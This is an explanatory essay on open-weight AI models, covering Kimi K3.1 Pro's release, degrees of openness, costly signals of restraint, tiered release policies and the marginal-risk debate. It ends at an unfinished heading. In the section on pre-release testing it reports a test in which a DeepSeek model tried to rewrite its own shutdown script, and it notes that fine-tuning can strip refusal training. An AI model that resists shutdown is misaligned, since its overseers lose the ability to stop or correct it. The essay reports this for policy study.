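# Open AI models and open data: how wide availability affects governance, restraint and credible signals

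## What is openly available, and what makes a signal credible

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter on their own computers. Some developers publish their models this way, while others keep them private and sell access. The difference matters for governance because many plans for limiting dangerous uses of AI assume that a few governments and firms hold the relevant capabilities and can choose to hold back. Free availability changes both what holding back accomplishes and what outsiders can conclude from it.

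Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example. Moonshot opened access to it on 23 October 2026 through its own apps and its API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot promised to release the full weights by 4 November, and on that day it put them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The model is strong, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on programming tasks. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 66.4% and 58.2%.

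### What a download hands over

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who has them has a working model without having paid to develop it. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), only about 104 billion are active at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation but not storage, because all the weights must still be in memory. The model accepts text and images and can take in around a million tokens (word fragments) at once.

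The download comes with most of what a competent engineer needs to start. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists commands for Transformers and vLLM, two free programs for running models. One command installs vLLM and another starts a private server. The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, so software written for a paid model can switch to the private copy with little change. Huawei has added support for its Ascend chips.

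The hardware is harder to get. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, or two bytes per weight. Heavy compression reduces that to about 1.4 terabytes, which is still far too large for a home computer with a consumer graphics card. But someone without a data centre can rent access to the model, including from hosts that Moonshot does not run. When Moonshot released the previous model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted seven companies already offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

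For the twelve days between launch and the release of the weights, Moonshot had the same powers over K3.1 Pro that OpenAI has over its models. It could refuse customers, close accounts, monitor requests for signs of abuse, and replace the model overnight if someone found a dangerous flaw. Publication ended these powers over every copy outside Moonshot's servers. Those copies will keep working even if Moonshot changes its mind or goes out of business. Moonshot receives no record of what people do with them, and a corrected version reaches only the users who choose to install it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, concludes in an explainer on open models that developers cannot control who has an open model or how people use and alter it, and that nobody can close or effectively contain it later.

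Moonshot still has some legal control over K3.1 Pro because it released the model under a licence it wrote itself. The predecessor's licence, which Willison quotes, requires model-hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once their group's revenue passes 20 million dollars in twelve months. Such a clause can bind a cloud company with a legal department, but it does nothing to stop an anonymous user.

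A developer cannot correct an open model after release, so any precaution meant to reach every copy must be taken beforehand. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the gain over K3, and the release still made far more hacking skill publicly available than K3 had. Another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test.

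### Degrees of openness

People often use "open" and "open source" interchangeably for AI models, but the terms differ in what an outsider receives. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Some closed models are used only inside the developer's organisation, while others are available through a website or an API, as the models behind ChatGPT are. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever else the developer withholds. Moonshot calls its own models open-weight, and Willison credits the company for not describing K3's licence as open source.

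"Open source" has a stricter meaning, taken from software, where it describes programs that come with readable source code and a licence allowing anyone to use, study, modify and share them. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the software definition, published a separate one for AI in 2024. Because nobody writes an AI model line by line, the organisation had to decide what counts as a model's source code. It chose the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and "Data Information", which must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

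A developer can meet that standard without handing over every file. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, divides training data by what the law allows:

- Data that anyone may copy and pass on: the developer must share it.
- Data that is public, or that others can obtain (for a fee, if need be): the developer must give full details of where to find it.
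- Data that nobody may share, such as medical records: the developer must describe it closely enough that a hospital, for instance, could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

The last category drew protests. FOSS Force (2025) listed the lack of a requirement for open training data among critics' main complaints about the definition, and reported that two of them, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unpersuaded a year later. The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to the small niche of systems that can be trained on open data alone, and would exclude it from fields like medicine. Both sides have a point, but they want the definition for different purposes. A programmer can often adapt a model without the original data, but an auditor needs that data to find out what went into the model.

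Few prominent models meet even the compromise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe the definition calls for. When volunteers tested the definition before its adoption, the models that passed were research projects such as Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute AI2. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, though both have downloadable weights.

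| Degree of openness | What the developer provides | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, internal | Nothing | Nothing | A laboratory's unreleased models |
| Closed, hosted | Answers through an app or API | Ask questions; sometimes customise the model under the developer's supervision | The models behind ChatGPT |
| Open-weight | Weights, usually with code to run them | Run, copy and alter the model, with only a licence in the way | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
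| Open source | Weights, training code and Data Information, on free terms | All of the above, and build a substantially equivalent model | OLMo |

For control, the important step in the table is from hosted to open-weight, because the developer can then no longer revoke access, monitor use or update the model. For trust, the step from open-weight to open source also matters. Moonshot's statement about cyberattack material concerns its training data, which outsiders cannot inspect if they have only the weights. They can measure how well K3.1 Pro hacks, but cannot check what the company removed from the data.

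### Models, datasets and software

The openly available materials are finished models, datasets and software. A model supplies a ready-made capability. A dataset lets someone create a capability or change an existing one, often by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small collection of examples. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. Software turns the model, which is stored as files of numbers, into a working service.

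Kimi K3.1 Pro is one example of an openly available model. Such models are already heavily used, and Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. Some developers also release datasets. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the data and training code with the weights. Almost every user of open models relies on software tools such as vLLM. Developers also give away more specialised components. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists those that Moonshot published with K3, including code for faster computation, a library that handles communication in mixture-of-experts models, and tools for running AI agents at scale.

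Irrevocability applies to every layer. A dataset or a program that thousands of people have copied is as hard to withdraw as a model.

### Why talk is cheap

Suppose a government announces that it will not build AI for attacking other countries' power grids. This is a promise of restraint, which here means any choice not to build, release or use a capability, or to stop others from doing so. The promise is valuable partly because a rival that believes it may slow its own programme. But a government that was secretly building such a system would make the same announcement, because it too would want its rival to slow down. Since the rival cannot observe intentions and either kind of government can easily make the announcement, the rival learns little from it.

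Scholars of strategy call such statements cheap talk. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure other countries about its use of advanced AI, give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example. They think years of consistent statements may shift a rival's estimate a little, but that such assurances are far too weak to be enough when a rival fears for its survival.

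A costly signal is a statement or act that others believe because an insincere sender would lose too much by sending it. Let *b* be what a sender gains if others believe the signal, and *c* what it loses by sending it. A sender will signal only if *b* is greater than *c*. Cheap talk has a *c* of zero, so everyone who would gain from being trusted will use it. A signal distinguishes sincere senders from insincere ones only if *b* is greater than *c* for the sincere senders but not for the insincere ones.

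Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to either government, and that the signal is letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. The sincere government would lose 2, in staff time and lost secrecy. The insincere one would lose 8, because it would have to dismantle or move its hidden project before the inspectors came. Only the sincere government would admit inspectors, so the rival could tell that it was sincere. If both governments lost 2, both would admit inspectors, and if both lost 8, both would refuse, so the rival would learn nothing in either case. A large loss is therefore not enough to make a signal credible, because the insincere sender has to lose more by sending it, or gain less from it, than the sincere one.

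### Four ways of paying

The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic for markets in the 1970s. In international relations, the usual starting point is *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), in which the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to make a threat or commitment believable. They can tie their hands by speaking publicly, so that voters or other political audiences at home would punish them for backing down later. They can also sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops.

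Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. These differences allow four combinations, of which Fearon had described two. Quek named the other two installment costs and reducible costs. CSET applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from October 2023.

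| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Accounting tools for the AI chips in data centres |
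| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can recover some of the cost | Investments in more interpretable models |

Tying hands is the least burdensome of these for an honest sender. A company that publicly commits to testing every model before release faces no penalty as long as it tests. If it skips a test and this becomes known, it may lose customers and the goodwill of regulators. The mechanism therefore works only if an audience can detect a breach and cares enough to punish it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

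Sunk costs need no such audience. A government that has built an expensive testing centre has spent the money whether or not it later acts on the results, and the spending is some evidence of what it values. But the spending doesn't change its later incentives. Patell and Guest show how this can defeat the signal in one extreme case, where a state expects AI to give it a decisive and lasting advantage over all its rivals. An aggressive state then has more to gain from its rivals' trust than a restrained one, because trust gives it time to become dominant. The aggressive state would therefore spend any sum that the restrained state would spend to reassure them, so no single *c* in the algebra above can lie below the restrained state's *b* and above the aggressive state's. The argument depends on the aggressive state valuing trust more. Where the sincere sender values it more, a sunk cost can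 still distinguish it from an insincere one.

Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where the construction is a sunk cost and the decades of guarding and maintenance are installments. Chip accounting is similar, with an initial outlay and then staff and upkeep every year. Future payments make a signal credible today only if the observer expects them to continue. Some are hard to escape, as when dismantling a facility would cost more than maintaining it. If the sender could quietly stop paying, Quek suggests that the signal may need tied hands to support it, which for chip accounting might mean a public pledge to keep the system running.

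Quek developed the idea of reducible costs for threats. A government that builds bomb shelters pays at once, and recovers part of the cost if war comes because it suffers fewer losses. Those smaller losses make its threat to fight more believable. For a promise of restraint, the sender must instead recover its costs by holding back. Patell and Guest propose escrow, in which a state hands over assets that it gets back if it keeps its commitment and forfeits if it does not. CSET's example of interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine, fits less neatly. A developer pays for the research at the start and could plausibly earn the money back through cheaper and quicker inspections later, which are worth most to a developer that intends to submit to them.

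In December 2017, Quek also tested how people respond to each mechanism by presenting 1,707 American adults with an imaginary dispute in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z leaves a piece of territory. Each participant read about one mechanism at one cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and installments, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, and only a cost of 10 made a clear difference. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even at 2. The result suggests that small gestures earn little trust unless the sender stands to get something back by keeping its word, but it applies only loosely to officials judging a promise about AI, because the participants were members of the public judging a threat between unnamed countries.

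CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds two complications that matter a great deal in AI. Companies may judge sacrifices differently from governments, or from companies in other countries, so a sacrifice that looks large to one side may look trivial to the other. The openness that makes a signal visible can also conflict with privacy and security, so even a sincere sender may have reasons to withhold some of the evidence.

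A promise to hold back a capability is a weaker signal when others can download something similar, because the sender gives up little by keeping the promise. It also does less to limit access, because anyone who wants the capability can get most of it elsewhere.

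## The case for testing and limiting the release of powerful models

One response to the spread of open models is to test powerful ones before releasing their weights, and to withhold the weights of any that prove dangerous. Supporters disagree about who should do the testing and what should count as dangerous, but they agree on most of the argument.

### Why test before release

The argument starts from the permanence of open releases, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as having "no undo button". The developer of a hosted model can wait to learn some things from experience, because it can still withdraw the model.

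Testing is more valuable when a model can't be withdrawn, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability its developer has missed, that testing would catch it half the time, and that the capability would cause 10 units of harm a month. Testing then has a 0.5% chance of preventing that harm. If the developer hosts the model and would withdraw it after a month of harm, testing prevents 0.05 units on average. If the weights are public and the harm continues for five years, testing prevents 3 units on average. If the delay for testing means losing 1 unit of benefits, testing is worthwhile for the open release but not for the hosted one. Five years of steady harm is probably too pessimistic, since people would learn to defend themselves, but with these numbers testing is worthwhile whenever the harm would last more than 20 months.

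Open release also removes the protections that a developer applies on its own servers, such as filters on requests and answers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in one test by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Someone running a private copy would not get that reduction. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training comes with the weights, but users can often undo it by fine-tuning.

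### One careless developer is enough

A cautious developer cannot protect the public alone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, give an example from 2025. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests, in which it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have run tests in private, but outsiders could not verify this.

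The risk that someone publishes a dangerous model grows with the number of developers. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Once the weights are public, the other developers' good judgement does not reduce the harm.

This also weakens a careful developer's reasons for caution. Suppose the company in the earlier example withholds its model, and a rival publishes an equally dangerous one six months later. Testing has then prevented only six months of harm, or 0.3 units on average, which is less than the loss from the delay. Six months is realistic. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber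 capability. The argument therefore supports a rule for all developers much better than it supports voluntary caution by one.

### Amodei's proposal: test every capable model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants such a rule but opposes a ban on open weights. He explained his position in a statement on Anthropic's website in late July 2026, after reports that American officials might bar US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

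He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build better AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Open weights have little effect on this risk, because the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only China's army and security ministry could use. To a lesser degree, he worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they don't reliably do what their developers intend. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, but argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

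Amodei asks for these measures instead:

- **Chip controls:** the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- **Action against distillation:** governments should deter companies from training models on the outputs of stronger ones on an industrial scale. Amodei says the practice can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
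- **Mandatory testing:** all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Only the testing requirement deals directly with release. The chip controls would help indirectly by making it harder for developers beyond the reach of American law to train powerful models. A serious risk in any of the three tested areas would presumably be grounds for withholding a model, but Amodei does not say what would count as failing, how capable a model must be to need testing, or who would run the tests.

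He is most worried about biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against the virus would take years even in the best case. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour the attackers. He would use testing to determine whether open models carry extra risk.

Amodei also says that testing must be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China has its own reasons to fear them. American policy was moving in a different direction in August 2026, when *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that US companies' open-weight models were exempt from the government's voluntary safety review.

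### Release in tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, would require developers to show credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate a model's risks before releasing it openly. This is stricter than blocking models that fail a test, because an inconclusive result also counts against release. They suggest that developers could use a format that the UK's AI Security Institute has developed, the safety case, which sets out precise claims about a system's safety with supporting evidence and arguments.

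Under the proposal by Özcan and colleagues, most models could remain open to everyone. When a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer could let only researchers with verified credentials download it, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Alternatively, researchers could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. The sandbox is safer, because a single verified researcher who leaked downloaded weights would make the model as available as an open release would. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to release at any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

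DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its models, announced its own tiered rule on 3 December 2026. The company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models. It makes separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the most dangerous in one area.

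| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines" (limits on acceptable risk), steps to reduce the risk, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

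DeepSeek, a leading open-weight developer, says it will test every candidate for open release without the guardrails that protect its hosted service. It will not release a model if it considers the remaining risk unacceptable, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek has thus accepted much of the case for testing, though it says it will continue to publish weights.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether DeepSeek follows the rule. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the ethics committee's members come from the company's own management and teams, although DeepSeek may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margins for L3 models.

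Another weakness of the L1 tier is that once any developer publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish slightly weaker ones through its standard procedure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, would fall into L1 on Moonshot's hacking test, where it scored slightly below DeepSeek's own V4.1-Flash. This makes some sense, because a weaker model adds little to what attackers already have, but each time a developer publishes a more dangerous model, later models can reach a higher level without extra scrutiny. Özcan and colleagues make a similar criticism of OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss, which also rested on a comparison with existing models.

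### Limits on training and research

The most far-reaching proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the United States. It aims to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it is safe to do so. Scher and colleagues fear that such a system would cause human extinction. They consider testing before release too late, because a sufficiently dangerous model could cause a catastrophe while its weights are still private.

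They would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting model could do, but nobody can reliably predict that. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, therefore limits the number of calculations used in training. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would block a model like it even without evidence that the model was dangerous. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology.

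The draft contains no general ban on publishing weights. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models that are already public, so they would cap further training of those models at 10²³ calculations. This would limit how much more capable anyone could make the models, but it would not stop people from removing their safeguards. Training runs below 10²² calculations would need no approval, and fine-tuning is usually far smaller. By a common rule of thumb (six calculations per active weight per token), fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on ten million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, less than a thousandth of the 10²² threshold.

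The draft is much stricter about published research. It restricts work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored facilities. The treaty's technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit, and member countries could not fund, host, teach or publish anything it prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

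Scher and colleagues justify these restrictions with an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations to train would take only 10²² a little over four years from now. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, could do those calculations in about a week. A limit on computation would therefore stop working if researchers kept publishing more efficient methods.

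Enforcement would also have to be severe, since one developer anywhere could defeat the treaty's purpose. The draft allows members to respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber operations or military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement. One step they recommend for now, much closer to Amodei's position, is for the United States to work with China on standards for open weights and for testing whether models could help someone build biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

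### The charge of regulatory capture

The most common objection is that rules of this kind would protect companies that sell closed models by making it harder for their competitors to release models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to serve the public end up serving established companies.

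Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this debate. It sells access to closed models, and Kimi K3 had just come close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, but they signed an open letter in July 2026 defending open weights. Anthropic did not, which led Sacks and others to accuse it of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

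He mainly replies that he opposes such a ban and wants the same tests for closed models, including Anthropic's. Anthropic has also backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. Axios reports that OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. This is some evidence that Anthropic will accept burdens on itself, although a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one.

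The reply is weaker for the rest of Amodei's proposal. Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models and are the main targets of his measures on chips and distillation, so Anthropic could gain from the proposal even without a ban.

But commercial interest cannot explain everyone's support for limits. The Centre for Future Generations and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do not sell models, and the institute's treaty would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from training more powerful ones. DeepSeek's policy restricts its own open releases, though it too could benefit if customers who cannot download its best model pay for the hosted version.

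The charge of capture is therefore a better argument against particular rules than against testing in general. It matters most for the details Amodei leaves open. If established companies chose the tests and the pass mark, they could use them to exclude competitors. That would be harder if an independent body ran the tests and published its criteria in advance.

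## The case for releasing models freely

Supporters of open release worry most that a few companies or governments will control the AI that everyone else depends on. They accept that publishing weights is permanent but see a benefit in it, because nobody can take a published model away from its users.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, calls on the US government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also calls on the government not to restrict ordinary distillation, and to use targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models. Nvidia's copy lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and the Linux Foundation. PPC Land (2026) counted 77, by then including Google and OpenAI, and Microsoft put the total above 270 on 3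 August.

The letter's signatories do not ask for every model to be open. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote when sharing it that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier. OpenAI could sign on those terms even though its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had just warned that the dominance of open-weight models might lead to "full AI communism" (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

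Many signatories would profit from open models. Shepard (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when AI is used more widely, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run the models. Anthropic has an equally clear commercial interest in closed models.

### Price, and models for small markets

The letter's first claim is that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model themselves. They can run a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when they need it.

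Open weights also hold prices down through competition. Any hosting company can offer the same open model, so a developer that charges far more than the running cost will lose customers. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on a general capability index. The price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had fallen by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, though better chips and methods explain part of that. DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices in August, but its customers could move to another host and keep the same model.

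Cheap weights do not guarantee that a service built on them will be cheap or will work. In Mozilla's survey for its July edition, 79% of developers used open models, but 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers mentioned high computing and infrastructure costs more than any other difficulty.

The benefits are clearest where no company would profit from building a product. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phone without a signal. In New Zealand, a broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Local control can conflict with unrestricted openness, since these communities keep control by limiting what others may do with their data.

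Countries can also adapt a foreign model instead of training their own. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model. In its contribution to a report by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, Ukraine described sovereignty as "owning the adaptation layer".

### Who holds power

The argument about power starts from the leverage a company gains when others depend on its model. If a tax office or an army relies on a model running on a foreign company's servers, the company can raise the price, change the model or end the service, and its government can order it to do so. A customer that fears losing access may give way on other matters to keep it. Someone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run it is much harder to pressure.

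In 2026, the US government suspended access to Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable closed models. Surman (2026) writes in *Mozilla President* that the suspension unnerved governments and companies around the world. Surman wants "middle powers" such as Canada and the EU to build open-source AI together so that they don't have to depend on Silicon Valley or Chinese laboratories. Canada's national strategy prioritises open-source AI, and the EU is developing procurement guidelines that favour open-source suppliers.

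For now, a country that switches to open models will often exchange an American supplier for a Chinese one. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. This dependence is milder, because China could block new releases but could not withdraw models already released. Still, countries need new releases to stay up to date. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* suggests that the supply may be tightening, citing Meta's decision on its Muse Spark model and signs of a similar move at Alibaba. It adds that Japan, India, Germany and South Korea are pursuing their own models, which could increase the supply if they publish the weights.

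Open weights offer less protection against an actor seeking decisive power. Even if everyone has the same model, a government with a hundred times as many chips as its rivals can run roughly a hundred times as many copies. It can also keep a better model secret, as Amodei fears China might. Supporters of open release can fairly reply that the government's rivals would be much safer with a slightly older model than with none.

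### Inspection and defence

The signatories also argue that openness makes AI safer. Outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails or attackers break into it, and relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. Open weights let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards.

Open weights allow research that an API does not. A researcher can study the model's internal calculations, run a test thousands of times without the developer's permission, and repeat it years later on the same version. But weights alone reveal little about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that data transparency is declining and that open-weight models overtook truly open-source ones in 2025.

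The signatories compare open models with open-source software, where public scrutiny has helped people find and fix flaws. The comparison works well for accidental faults, because the owner of a vulnerable web server wants the corrected version, but badly for misuse, because a criminal has no reason to replace a useful model with a safer one.

Their other safety claim is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability. This claim is most persuasive for cybersecurity, where a bank can run an open model on its own computers and search its software for weaknesses without showing the code to an outside company. The claim is weaker for pandemic viruses, as Amodei argues, because the balance between attack and defense depends on how quickly defenders can turn what they learn into protection.

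The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Evidence from actual misuse would come too late for an open model, so this standard would work only if tests before release also counted as demonstrating harm.

### What Chinese developers say

Moonshot gives similar reasons for its releases, without the emphasis on American leadership. The company said it published K3 to speed up the use of advanced AI and promote research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026) reports that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in a March 2026 speech that open models were becoming a new standard and that hardware makers often had to prove their products' performance on them.

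Publishing K3's weights also allowed other companies to serve people whom Moonshot could not. Krywko notes that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it did not have enough computing capacity.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave investors a longer explanation in a four-hour meeting that later leaked. He said DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and could make money while doing so, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Liang expects China to supply AI to the world and push down its price, as it did with manufactured goods. The dangers of AGI never came up in the meeting, although DeepSeek has since adopted its tiered release policy.

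### The marginal-risk test

People who argue about open release often confuse what a model can do with how much harm its release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating this added harm, or marginal risk. The last column of the table below applies the steps to an invented case of fraudulent emails tailored to each victim.

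| Step | Question | Fraudulent emails |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Criminals write to bank customers |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | Criminals already write such emails by hand or with closed models |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Email filters and banks' checks on transfers |
| Evidence of marginal risk | How much harm do open models add despite those defences? | Additional victims who lose money |
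| Ease of defending | Can defenders adapt to the new risk? | Providers improve their filters |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer? | Filters may fail to keep up with better emails |

Suppose criminals send 10 million of these emails a year without open models, and filters stop 95%, so 500,000 arrive. An open release raises the number sent to 14 million, so 700,000 arrive, 200,000 more than before. If providers respond by improving their filters to stop 97%, only 420,000 arrive, fewer than before the release. But if providers would have made the same improvement anyway, only 300,000 would have arrived without the release, so the release still adds 120,000. Defences reduce a release's marginal risk only if they work against the extra attacks or exist because of the release.

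Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to review studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concluded that the research was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk, partly because the studies had examined different steps. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also used marginal risk in a July 2024 report on open weights, which recommended that the government monitor the risks but, for now, not restrict open models.

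Kapoor and colleagues asked how much harm would occur without open models. OpenAI, in its decision on gpt-oss, and DeepSeek, in its L1 tier, have since included existing open models in the baseline. Under the newer baseline, if each of ten releases adds 10% to the harm that was possible before it, each may look acceptable, but together they multiply the possible harm by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

Each baseline suits a different decision. A developer deciding whether to publish one model should include the models others have already published in its baseline, because withholding its own would not remove theirs. A government deciding on a rule for all developers should consider the whole series of releases, since the rule could prevent many of them.

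Closed models also make the baseline harder to set. A closed model may be able to help with a cyberattack but refuse most such requests, and its developer can close an attacker's account. The comparison should therefore use the help an attacker can actually get from the model, which may be much less than its full capability. Biological attacks are even harder to assess, because there is no record of such a catastrophe from which to estimate the existing risk. Supporters of free release and of mandatory testing could both accept the six steps and still disagree about who must provide the missing evidence.

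### Gold's proposal for compulsory release

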